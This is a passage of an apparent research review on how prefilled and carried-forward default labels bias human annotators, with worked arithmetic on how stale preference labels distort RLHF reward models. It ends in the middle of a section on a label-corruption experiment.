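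People's attitudes mattered more. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favorably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, while skeptics caught more errors but also overturned more correct figures. The researchers didn't assign attitudes at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

Participants spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it rightly or wrongly, so the time spent on an item was a poor indicator of whether they had caught an error. The experiment shows how the effort of rejecting a suggestion changes people's answers, but it had no version without a suggested figure, so it can't show how many of their mistakes they would have made on a blank form.

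### Prefilled grammar and its mixed record

Linguists have used prefilled labels for decades. To train and test programs that analyze grammar, they need sentences that people have labeled with each word's part of speech and its relation to other words. Correcting a program's output is an obvious shortcut. In 1993, "Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English: The Penn Treebank", which describes an influential collection of such sentences, reported that correcting a program's part-of-speech labels was faster than labeling from scratch and gave better, more consistent results. Many later projects used the same method.

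In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested the shortcut with five trained students and 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. They used two parsers, Turbo and RBG, which are programs that work out a sentence's grammatical structure. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch, a second reviewed that analysis, and two others each reviewed the output of a different parser. The researchers then scored both parsers against each of the three sets of reviewed labels. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser matched the labels on both the grammatical relation and the word at its other end.

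| Labels used for grading | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's analysis, reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored equally well against the first standard, but each outscored the other by several points when the standard was based on its own output. Each parser also scored higher against a standard based on the other's output than against one based on a student's analysis, because the parsers shared some tendencies that people don't have.

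High scores could simply mean that reviewers tolerate acceptable analyses they wouldn't have written themselves. So the fifth student compared the versions without knowing where they came from. Where the versions differed, the student preferred the one based on a student's analysis 57 to 64 percent of the time. This figure was 74 to 85 percent when a reviewer had approved an answer that only one of the parsers had given, but only 52 to 58 percent when both parsers had given the same answer.

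Reviewers had to delete a mark beside every word they approved, so they couldn't accept an analysis by doing nothing. They also didn't know whether the analysis came from a person or a program. A displayed answer can therefore bias trained annotators toward it even when it isn't accepted by default and they have no reason to trust its source.

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They compared fully manual analysis with correcting the output of a highly accurate parser, and found that correction was faster and more consistent without lowering quality. The parser's accuracy may explain some of the difference from the findings of Berzak and colleagues, who trained their parsers on ordinary web text and then applied them to learners' essays. The essays contained grammatical mistakes, so the parsers gave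 reviewers many wrong answers to correct. A more accurate parser leaves fewer errors for reviewers to miss. The greater consistency is weaker evidence of quality, since a shared starting point raises agreement by itself.

### Video segments that annotators rework

The newest experiment on prefilled labels had similar results for speed and agreement. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) asked 18 volunteers to divide surveillance videos into events, name each event and say whether it was normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labeled five videos from scratch and five in which a model had already proposed the events.

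The volunteers took an average of 146 seconds with the proposals and 190 without, or 23 percent less time. They accepted only 24 percent of the proposed events unchanged. They moved the start or end of 65 percent, relabeled half, and reversed the normal-or-abnormal verdict on 32 percent, but they deleted none. They may have thought carefully about each event while working within a set of events they would not have chosen themselves.

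Agreement between volunteers rose modestly, from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 means they divided the video identically. The increase seems to come mostly from timing. With the proposals, volunteers' end times for the same event varied much less, while the variety of names and verdicts hardly changed. This is reassuring if it matters little whether a fight ends at second 40 or 42.

Gutiérrez and colleagues also compared each volunteer's labels with a consensus of the six people who had labeled the same video. Agreement was almost the same with and without the proposals. However, the consensus included the volunteer's own labels and the labels made with proposals, so this comparison can't detect whether the proposals had shifted the consensus itself.

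Drawing events on a timeline or linking every word in a sentence takes many small actions, and a good prefilled answer saves most of them. Recording a preference can take one click, so prefilling it saves little time unless the labeler reads less. This difference may explain why suggestions saved time in the video and grammar studies but not in the conversation-theme task, where choosing a label was also quick.

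### The previous item on a blank form

Labels can depend on the interface even if the form displays no earlier answer. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) call this *Annotation Sensitivity*, a term that also covers the effects on models trained on the labels. They had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using five layouts assigned at random. Annotators marked 26.8 percent of the tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, and 33.5 percent when they answered the hate speech question for a whole batch before starting on offensive language.

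Kern and colleagues trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the model trained on the single-screen labels was the least accurate, though only by 2 or 3 points. For hate speech, the models' predictions agreed with one another more than the labels did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the labels from different layouts scored 0.48 to 0.60 and the predictions 0.75 to 0.84. Training evidently averaged out some but not all of the disagreement.

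To isolate the influence of the previous item, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalyzed several datasets in which crowdworkers had labeled items one after another. In simplified form, their model is

yₜ = β₀ + β₁yₜ₋₁ + β₂gₜ + error,

where yₜ is the worker's label for the present item, yₜ₋₁ is the worker's label for the item before, and gₜ is an expert's label for the present item, or an average over many workers. If workers judged every item on its merits, β₁ would be about zero. A positive value means that labels resemble the ones before them, and a negative value means that workers tend to switch. For yes-or-no labels, Mathur and colleagues used the logistic version of the model.

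One dataset asked workers which of two events in a text had happened first, which is a pairwise choice, but about a fact rather than a preference. Among workers who matched the experts at least 60 percent of the time, the odds of giving an answer were about 43 percent lower if the worker had given that same answer, rather than the other one, to the previous item (β₁ = −0.57). In a yes-or-no task on whether one sentence followed from another, the odds were about 16 percent lower. Workers may have expected the two answers to balance out (the gambler's fallacy), or may have judged each item by contrast with the last.

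Preference labelers who expect A and B to win about equally often could behave in the same way. A default that copies the last position would push them in the opposite direction. The two influences might then partly cancel, leaving labels that looked independent even though both the labelers' expectations and the default had tied each label to earlier ones.

Scores for machine translations showed the reverse pattern, as workers tended to give a higher score after a high one. They rated on a 100-point slider that always started in the middle. The effect was small for reliable workers (β₁ = 0.03) and faded as they went through a batch, but it was more than six times as strong among workers whose ratings failed the quality checks. Averaging many workers' ratings didn't remove it, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. Even with 15 workers per translation, translations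 that followed a poor one scored 0.12 standard deviations lower than translations that followed a good one. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker, which turns a shared bias into noise that averaging can reduce.

Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, also found a contrast effect when people rated how positive customer reviews were, from 1 to 5. Across 17 experiments with 1,640 annotators, people who began with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and people who began with very negative ones gave higher scores. For food reviews, the average error was 0.58 points after subtracting the unavoidable error from rounding to whole numbers. Three practice reviews chosen to give a balanced start cut it to 0.47, while three random ones cut it to 0.54, so about a third of the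 benefit came from having any practice at all.

In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) had people judge the sizes of circles so that taste wouldn't affect the answers. They showed 240 people five circles, one at a time, and asked how each ranked in size among the five. Two people saw each of the 120 possible orders. Scores for the first circle clustered toward the middle, presumably because people were leaving room for larger and smaller ones, and scores for later circles were more spread out.

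In a second experiment, 50 people rated ten circles, of which the last five were large. People who had started with five small circles gave the large ones an average of 9.0 out of 10, while people who had just seen the same five large circles gave them 6.8. A third experiment suggests that this effect isn't only a failure of memory. The last circle was slightly larger than the first, with three even larger ones in between. Of the 25 people who remembered that the last was larger than the first, 16 had still given scores that put the two in the wrong order.

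This kind of contrast should distort a choice between two responses less than a rating of a single response. If an excellent pair makes the next two responses both look a point worse, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the choice. The previous pair could still affect a slider that records how much better one response is, because a labeler who has just seen a very large difference may call a moderate one slight. None of these studies measured either effect on preference labels.

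### Longer runs without a default

A carry-forward default should produce long runs of identical labels, but runs can also lengthen when nothing is prefilled. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets, mostly in Setswana. Nothing was prefilled, and the students couldn't see one another's labels. Runs of the same label averaged about 1.4 to 1.5 tweets in the training batch and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to less than 9.

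Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot", meaning that annotators repeated a label without thinking about each tweet. The growth was clear for two of the three students, and their long runs became more common at about the same time as agreement within the group fell. But run length also depends on how common each label is. If successive labels are independent and label k makes up a share pₖ of them, the probability that two neighbors match is the sum of the squared shares, and the average run length is about

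1 / (1 − Σpₖ²).

With three equally common labels, the average run length is 1.5. In the final dataset, about 15 percent of tweets were positive, 42 percent negative and 43 percent neutral, which gives 1.62. A batch with 60 percent neutral, 30 percent negative and 10 percent positive tweets would give 1.85 even if the annotators considered every tweet carefully. So a moderate change in the mix of labels could produce the whole increase, and Abdulmumin and colleagues don't describe any adjustment for it. Runs can also get longer because tweets about the same event sit next to each other, or because an annotator has come to use "neutral" more freely.

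The students may also have sped up simply because they were getting better at the task. Their speed increased most between the first and second batches, while agreement was still high. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after the pace had leveled off, and tweets labeled quickly did not show more disagreement than others. Agreement was much lower when the students labeled a tweet more than a day apart than when they labeled it less than a minute apart, but the long gaps were concentrated in the later batches, so the effect of the gap is hard to separate from that of fatigue.

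### A model's label and one's own

Most of the prefilled labels in these experiments came from a model, or participants believed they did. The experiments only partly separate trust in the model from anchoring and response inertia. In the study of conversation themes, people agreed strongly with suggestions whether or not a note said they came from AI. In the grammar study, nobody knew where the prefilled labels came from, but the labels still influenced people's answers. Yet in the emissions study, people who liked AI accepted more of the mistakes attributed to it.

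A labeler's own earlier verdict might be harder to correct than any of these. Some model mistakes, such as swapped digits, can look odd because a person would not make them. But a labeler who misread the guideline last month may misread it the same way today, and then the old verdict will look right. Still, people may feel freer to change their own answer than to overrule a colleague or a system they consider more accurate.

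Error rates also differ. More than half of the scored figures in the emissions study were wrong, and the video volunteers changed three quarters of the proposed events. Most carried-forward preference labels would probably still be right, so labelers would see few errors and might stop looking for them.

An experiment could separate trust from inertia by giving labelers the same pairs with the same old verdicts. It would randomly vary whether the interface attributes the verdict to the labeler, a colleague or a model, and whether it shows the verdict beside an empty form or preselects it. The effect of the stated source would measure trust, and the effect of preselection would measure inertia. No such experiment appears to exist for preference labels.

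## Whether the survey findings apply to preference labels

Until someone runs such an experiment, the case against carry-forward defaults in preference labeling rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The interface displays or records an earlier verdict.
2. The correct verdict is sometimes different.
3. Labelers sometimes fail to notice this.
4. Their failures do not cancel out.

If all four premises are true, the labels will lean toward old verdicts. Surveys provide some evidence for similar premises about jobs and benefits, but any of the four could be false for preferences. Whether an interface displays an earlier verdict depends on how a project sets up its tool, and it is unknown how many projects display one. The other three premises need evidence from tasks that resemble preference labeling.

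### Whether the correct verdict changes

If the responses and the guideline haven't changed, the old verdict is usually still a good answer, and relabeling from scratch costs money and introduces new mistakes. In the earlier model of wrong defaults, the default did better than a blank form as long as fewer than about 12 percent of correct verdicts had flipped and labelers never overturned a correct default. A team that only wants a second look at last month's labels may well be below that limit, and the objection succeeds for such a team.

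It is weaker when the team has changed its question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, measured how far people's choices move when the interface or the training changes. Participants compared short paths that a vehicle had taken across a grid. They had already learned that the vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. One path might have more points so far, while the other shows better decisions because it heads for the goal. The researchers tried to push people toward one measure or the other. The table shows how often choices matched each measure, with the comparison group first.

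| What the researchers did | Choices that matched the points so far | Choices that matched the quality of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number for each path | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people to use the measure | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people on one game and tested them on another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

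In the last experiment, the comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead made choices follow the points earned so far more closely, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" changed little, perhaps because people were already judging the paths that way. The question about decision-making had no significant effect in a version of the game that involved chance, either. A new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", made choices follow the quality of the decisions more closely, although the researchers had meant it to favor a different measure.

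Within each experiment, all the groups had learned the same scoring, so these shifts came from how people turned the scores into preferences. If a few words can shift preferences, a revised guideline can presumably reverse some verdicts too. The display experiment is also relevant to defaults, because nobody told participants to use the numbers on the screen and many evidently did. But those numbers were accurate, so it made sense to follow them, whereas it doesn't make sense to follow an outdated verdict. The evidence from the other experiments is also weaker, because they had only nine or ten people in each group, while the display experiment had 124 participants in total.

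A recorded verdict may also have been wrong from the start. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an extreme case in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset whose scores were corrupted by a bug. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only months after the dataset's release, by inspecting examples by hand. If a project had used the original verdicts as defaults, its labelers would have started from the wrong answer almost half the time.

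### Preferences that have no fixed answer

A person either has a temporary contract or doesn't, whatever they tell an interviewer. There may be no such fact about which of two chatbot responses a labeler prefers. If the labeler has no settled view, keeping the old answer is no more mistaken than making up a new one, and it is unclear in what sense a carried-forward label would be wrong.

Ghafouri and colleagues give reasons to take this seriously. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the cases the person had no real preference, and that in 14 they had formed one on the spot from whatever came to mind.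 They attributed only one case to a real preference that was still unsettled. They chose these cases because the ratings conflicted, so the figures don't show how common such ratings are. They also had to infer what people were thinking from the exchanges and the scores.

Judgments of text aren't always this unstable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings remained highly stable when they saw the same pair much later in reverse order. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality. Stability also depends on how strongly people prefer one response. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent after three days that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

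Still, the argument against defaults doesn't require a true preference. The effect of a default that displays B can be defined as

P(labeler submits B | form displays B) − P(labeler submits B | blank form).

If this is above zero, the interface has influenced the label, whether or not B is the right answer. The influence is more harmful when preferences are weak. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. If that person filled in ten blank forms, they would choose A seven or eight times on average, and the labels would reflect the weak preference. If the first answer became the default and the labeler never changed it, all ten labels would be identical. The preference would then look certain, and there would be a one-in-four chance that every label was B.

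### Noticing the wrong response

Wu has also run the closest experiment to date on whether preference labelers notice a wrong verdict. Fifty people, recruited on Prolific, an online research platform, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After half of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four of these pages showed the response the person had rejected.

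In 18 of the 200 trials with a swap (9 percent), participants said the response they were shown was not the one they had chosen. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which correctly mentioned Venus. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

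This experiment tested whether participants noticed a swap, not how they responded to a carry-forward default. They had already submitted their choices, and the new page asked them to explain a choice, not to make it again. The two responses were no longer side by side, and no "A" or "B" label revealed the swap. With a carry-forward default, a labeler can usually see both responses, so even someone who has forgotten the earlier choice can find that the selected response is worse, which should make errors easier to catch. On the other hand, the new page appeared less than a second after the choice, whereas a preference label might come back after weeks.

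Participants' silence also overstates how many were fooled. In 34.5 percent of trials, the reasons they gave fitted the response they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered it. In 21 percent the reasons clearly fitted the swapped response, and in 35.5 percent they were too vague to tell. People therefore adopted the swapped response in between 21 and 57 percent of trials, not 91 percent. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu points out that the data are the same either way, because a labeler who notices a wrong label and says nothing leaves it in place.

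The study's detection rate is less certain than 200 trials would suggest, because all 18 objections came from 11 people. Participants also agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance, which suggests that many of the pairs were close in quality or that people weren't reading carefully. People may notice a swap more often when one response is much better.

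The result is most relevant to tools that copy a screen position, because these tools select the rejected text whenever the responses have switched sides, much as Wu's page did. The mistake might affect later judgments. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, researchers misled people about which of two faces they had preferred, and the false preference carried over into their later choices.

### Judging what is on the screen

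The German survey respondents who accepted a false reminder mostly seem to have had trouble remembering when a benefit had ended. Labelers don't have to remember anything, because both responses are in front of them. If poor recall explains the survey results, they may have little bearing on preference labels.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of translation quality, provides the best evidence for this objection. In the study, professional translators reviewed translations that already had errors marked. The earlier marks came from the same translator, a colleague or a program, and the reviewers didn't know which. The table shows what the reviewers did with those marks.

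| Source of the earlier marks | Kept unchanged (Chinese–English) | Kept unchanged (English–German) |
|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Another translator | 61.9% | 67.3% |
| A program | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| False marks planted by the researchers | 12.8% | 24.8% |

The translators were clearly checking the marks they saw. They deleted or changed almost a fifth of their own and found many errors they had missed the first time. The planted marks are the closest thing to wrong defaults, and the translators kept a far smaller share of them than the 64 percent of false reminders that the German respondents let stand.

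Reviewing seems to have improved the judgments too. Riley and colleagues used the marks to calculate which of two translations each person considered better. Before reviewing, two translators working separately agreed on 53 percent of these comparisons for Chinese–English and 57 percent for English–German. When both had reviewed earlier marks, those figures rose to 57 and 66 percent. The two had started from different people's marks, so a shared starting point can't explain the increase, as it could in several of the earlier annotation studies. A second look at the text might explain it, because the study had no group that spent the same extra time on a blank form. But reviewing a program's marks took no longer than starting from scratch, and it also brought people's judgments closer to the reviewed human marks.

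This is good evidence that showing earlier judgments can help, though the task suits this approach unusually well. A translation can contain many errors, so a reviewer can add those that the first person missed, whereas a preference label is a single choice. The planted marks were also easy to reject, because the researchers had placed them on random words and labeled them as major errors. An outdated preference label is probably harder to reject, because it was once correct and the response it favors usually still has some merit. Beck and colleagues found that people left 69 percent of wrong figures uncorrected when they had to apply a rule to spot the error, even though the relevant table was on the screen.

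Defaults can also change choices when people have nothing to remember and no facts to look up. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose between lotteries with the same average payout, one riskier than the other. With no default, 66 percent chose the safer lottery. When the riskier one was the default, about two thirds kept it, even though the researchers had added a third lottery to make the safer one look better. Only one person mentioned convenience as a reason, and most of those who kept the default seem to have thought about switching.

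People's stated reasons aren't always reliable, however. Wu recalls a study in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Image labelers can also see everything they need to make a judgment. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) reports that proposed labels significantly biased the annotations of ambiguous images in several datasets, though some earlier studies had found the effect negligible. Seeing the material therefore probably reduces the error a lot when a wrong answer is obvious, but much less when both answers are defensible.

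### Pay and checks

Survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Labelers have more reason to read carefully, because projects pay them, test them and can dismiss them. The translators in Riley and colleagues' study were professionals who regularly did this work, which may partly explain why they accepted few of the planted errors.

But professional standards did not prevent the bias in every case. Half of the English–German translators kept at most about 13.5 percent of the planted marks, while one kept 78.8 percent. A project that relied on that translator for a batch of labels would have had a serious problem, even if its average looked fine. Pay alone may not help much either. Wu's participants were paid and had approval rates of at least 95 percent on earlier tasks, and the small bonus for accuracy in Beck and colleagues' study made no clear difference.

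Checks help only if they distinguish correct labels from those that people have merely left unchanged. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a quality-control method for annotation, gives the example of a labeler who prefers the longer of two responses although the shorter is better. Two reviewers in turn see and approve this choice. Their approval could mean that the label is right or that they also favor long responses.

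Suppose that 80 percent of labels are right, and that reviewers approve 90 percent of right labels and 30 percent of wrong ones. If the two reviewers judge independently, a label that both approve is right about 97 percent of the time. If they share a bias so strong that the second always agrees with the first, the figure is only 92 percent. Assuming independence would then put the error rate among approved labels at 3 percent when it is really nearly 8 percent. A displayed verdict could create this kind of dependence even between reviewers who share no bias.

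Agreement between labelers has the same weakness. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), people who saw suggested labels for tweets agreed with one another more and were more accurate. But agreement would also have risen if they had accepted bad suggestions, so the researchers had to look separately at which suggestions people rejected.

### Whether the errors cancel

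Random labeling errors do limited damage because they partly cancel over many labels, provided they are independent and centered on a stable preference. But if something keeps pushing labelers in the same direction, it biases the average however many labels a project collects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* about stressful working conditions, which they hypothesize, but haven't tested, might change what labelers prefer. The reasoning applies equally to defaults.

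A default that several people see pushes them all toward the same answer. Suppose five labelers judge the same pair, and the project records the majority verdict. If each has a 15 percent chance of making a mistake on a blank form, the majority is wrong about 3 percent of the time. If all five instead see the same wrong default, and each has a 25 percent chance of leaving it in place, about the rate for planted marks in English–German, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time. If that chance is 64 percent, as with the false reminders in Germany, it is wrong 75 percent of the time. Once labelers miss more than half of the wrong defaults, adding labelers makes the result worse.

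Errors may still cancel across pairs, depending on why the verdicts went out of date. When a guideline stops rewarding thoroughness and starts rewarding brevity, almost every stale label errs in favor of the longer response. But if verdicts changed because a model regenerated some responses, some stale labels will favor long responses and others short ones, so the errors will look more like random noise. The premise that failures don't cancel is therefore well founded for guideline revisions but doubtful for changes with no common direction.

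### What consistency can and can't show

Looking for inconsistent labelers might help a project find bad labels. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They found that removing inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6 percent of majority verdicts on harm, which seems to support this approach. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated harm 13.2 points higher on average.

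Inconsistency here doesn't mean changing one's answer to the same question. For each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within the theme / variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings.

A low ratio means that someone rated prompts on the same theme alike. This could reflect stable values, but someone who carefully separates mild prompts from dangerous ones on the same theme will have a higher ratio. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, the majority verdict flipped for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the consistent ones were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

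Defaults make consistency even harder to interpret, because a labeler who never changes them looks perfectly consistent. The problem is worst after a guideline revision. If the revision reverses 30 percent of verdicts, a labeler who applies it perfectly will repeat only 70 percent of the old verdicts, and so will look less reliable than one who accepts every default.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

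No published study appears to have tested the whole argument. Riley and colleagues displayed earlier judgments, but these were about translation errors, not about which response was better. Wu used pairwise preferences, but without a default. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed what the form displayed, but never displayed an earlier judgment.

A project about to revise its guideline could run the missing experiment during its normal work. It would start with pairs already labeled on blank forms under the old guideline. Experts who hadn't seen those labels would decide the correct verdicts under the new one. A few weeks later, labelers would judge the pairs again, and the tool would randomly give each pair one of three forms: a blank form, a form with the old verdict displayed beside empty options, or a form with the old verdict already selected. Both responses would stay on the screen,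 and if they switched sides, the tool would keep the old verdict with the response originally preferred.

The project would then compare error rates separately for pairs whose correct verdict had changed and pairs whose verdict had not. Let c be the share that changed. Let f₁ and f₀ be the error rates on blank forms for changed and unchanged pairs, and let q and d be the matching rates when the old verdict is already selected. The default changes the overall error rate by

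c(q − f₁) − (1 − c)(f₀ − d).

If q is no higher than f₁, labelers notice outdated verdicts as well as they judge pairs afresh, and the worry from surveys doesn't apply to that kind of revision. If q is higher, the default is producing stale labels, although it could still reduce errors overall. Suppose 10 percent of verdicts changed and labelers make mistakes on 15 percent of blank forms. If the default raises the error rate to 40 percent on changed pairs and lowers it to 8 percent on the rest, the overall rate falls from 15 to 11.2 percent. The labels would be better on average but much worse on the pairs the revision was meant to correct. The form with the verdict displayed beside empty options would show how much of the effect comes from seeing the old answer and how much from having it preselected.

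A modest experiment would be enough. Detecting a rise in errors from 15 to 25 percent takes about 250 judgments of changed pairs for each form, at the usual 5 percent significance level and with an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. If a tenth of the verdicts changed, each form would need 2,500 judgments, for a total of 7,500, or somewhat more because answers from the same labeler tend to be alike. At one to ten dollars a label, that would cost $7,500 to $75,000. Using mostly changed pairs would be cheaper, but labelers would soon learn that the defaults were often wrong and check them more carefully than in ordinary work.

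The project could test pairs with no agreed right answer by using ones on which earlier labelers disagreed. The form would show one of their real verdicts, picked at random, and the project would compare how often people chose response B after seeing a verdict for B with how often they chose it after seeing a verdict for A. Any difference beyond chance would come from the display, even if nobody knew which response was better.

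## What a reward model learns from carried-forward labels

Wrong preference labels affect a language model through the reward model's scores. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and what they have in common. Nobody appears to have trained a reward model on labels from a carry-forward default, so the evidence comes from arithmetic with the Bradley–Terry model and from experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted labels.

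### Old verdicts, random flips and copied positions

Suppose a project revises its guideline to favor concise answers. A concise answer won 20 percent of comparisons with a long one under the old guideline and should win 70 percent under the new one. If the answers differ only in length, correct labels would train the reward model to score concise answers higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85.

If labelers leave a share s of the old verdicts in place without reconsidering them, the proportion of recorded comparisons that concise answers win is

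0.7(1 − s) + 0.2s = 0.7 − 0.5s.

When s is 20 percent of the labels, concise answers win 60 percent of the time, and their lead in score falls by more than half, to 0.41.

Random flips do slightly less damage. If a response should win with probability p, and each label flips with probability ε, the response wins in the data with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), according to *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). When 20 percent of labels flip, concise answers win 62 percent of comparisons, for a lead of 0.49.

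A default that copies a screen position does even less damage if the tool shuffles which side each answer appears on, because the copied labels are then random. Half of them are correct anyway, so copying the position for 20 percent of labels is equivalent to flipping 10 percent at random. The table shows how often concise answers win in each case, with their score lead in parentheses.

| Share of labels affected | Old verdicts | Random flips | Copied positions |
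|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% (0.62) | 66% (0.66) | 68% (0.75) |
| 20% | 60% (0.41) | 62% (0.49) | 66% (0.66) |
| 40% | 50% (0) | 54% (0.16) | 62% (0.49) |
| 50% | 45% (−0.20) | 50% (0) | 60% (0.41) |
| 60% | 40% (−0.41) | 46% (−0.16) | 58% (0.32) |

Once old verdicts make up more than 40 percent of the labels, the reward model ranks long answers above concise ones, contrary to the new guideline. Random flips reverse the ranking only when they affect more than 50 percent of labels. Copied positions never reverse it, because concise answers would win half the time even if every label were a copy. The 40 percent threshold may not be hard to reach. If every pair displayed its old verdict and labelers left wrong ones uncorrected as often as the German survey respondents did, concise answers would win only about 38 percent of comparisons, less than the half they need to rank higher.

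*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about errors tied to position. Labelers may make more mistakes when the better response is second than when it is first. For a reward model, this is equivalent to flipping labels at random, at a rate equal to the average of the two error rates weighted by how often each order occurs. The two are equivalent because swapping the responses reverses both the label and the sign of the score difference. If the first response is better in 80 percent of pairs, and labelers mislabel half of the other 20 percent and make no other errors, the equivalent flip rate is 10 percent.

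The proof requires error rates that depend only on position and stay below 50 percent. Nishimori and colleagues mention, as an example of one-sided error, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to those of an older model. If the tool shuffles the sides, that annotator's errors depend on which model wrote the response, so the proof doesn't cover them. The proof also doesn't cover a default that carries forward "model M" or "the longer response".

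### How stale labels change trade-offs

Real answers differ in more than length. Suppose that accuracy is also worth 0.85 points under both guidelines. With correct labels, a long, accurate answer ties with a concise, less accurate one. If 20 percent of labels flip at random, both qualities are worth 0.49 and the two answers still tie. If 20 percent of labels are verdicts from the old guideline, accuracy is still worth 0.85 but conciseness only 0.41, so the long answer wins by 0.44. Stale labels therefore change the weight of accuracy relative to conciseness in the reward model, whereas random flips weaken both preferences equally.

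General weakening is the easier problem to fix. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a simple case where doubling a simulated labeler's randomness has the same effect as halving every difference in quality. If the labeler used to rank a pair correctly 90 percent of the time, it now does so only 75 percent of the time. When every score gap is halved, a developer can compensate by optimizing harder against the scores. This remedy is only approximate for labels flipped at a fixed rate, because the flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. It doesn't work at all for stale labels, because optimizing harder also adds pressure towards every quality that kept its full value.

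A pairwise label records which response won but not why. A reward model can therefore learn to reward an irrelevant feature that tends to accompany good responses, as *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed. After the guideline revision, the common feature of the winners in the stale labels is length, and the reward model has no information showing that these wins came from a rule that no longer applies.

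### Fewer independent judgments

A default can make labels less informative even when it favors neither response. Suppose it carries each verdict forward through a conversation, so that a mistake in the first turn tends to recur in later ones. A project collects 3,000 labels, five from each of 600 conversations, and errors within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The usual formula for clustered data gives the number of independent labels that would measure an average equally well:

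n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 3,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1,000.

Here n is the number of labels, m the number per conversation and ρ the correlation. If the project estimates that concise answers win 60 percent of comparisons, the margin of error is about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 3,000 independent labels. Labeling more turns of the same conversations would hardly reduce it, since with a correlation of 0.5 the labels from one conversation, however long, provide no more information than two independent labels. Labeling new conversations would reduce the margin of error much more.

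The formula is only a rough guide for a reward model, which estimates far more than one average, and it leaves out bias. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, a reward model fits the average of labels made under different conditions. In the example with 20 percent old verdicts, more labels of the same kind would therefore make the estimate more precise without moving it from the wrong value of 60 percent.

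### Corrupting labels on purpose

Wu's study of swapped choices, described above, also tested how much label corruption a reward model can tolerate. Wu took 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of them at random. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The test set of 8,552 pairs kept its original labels.

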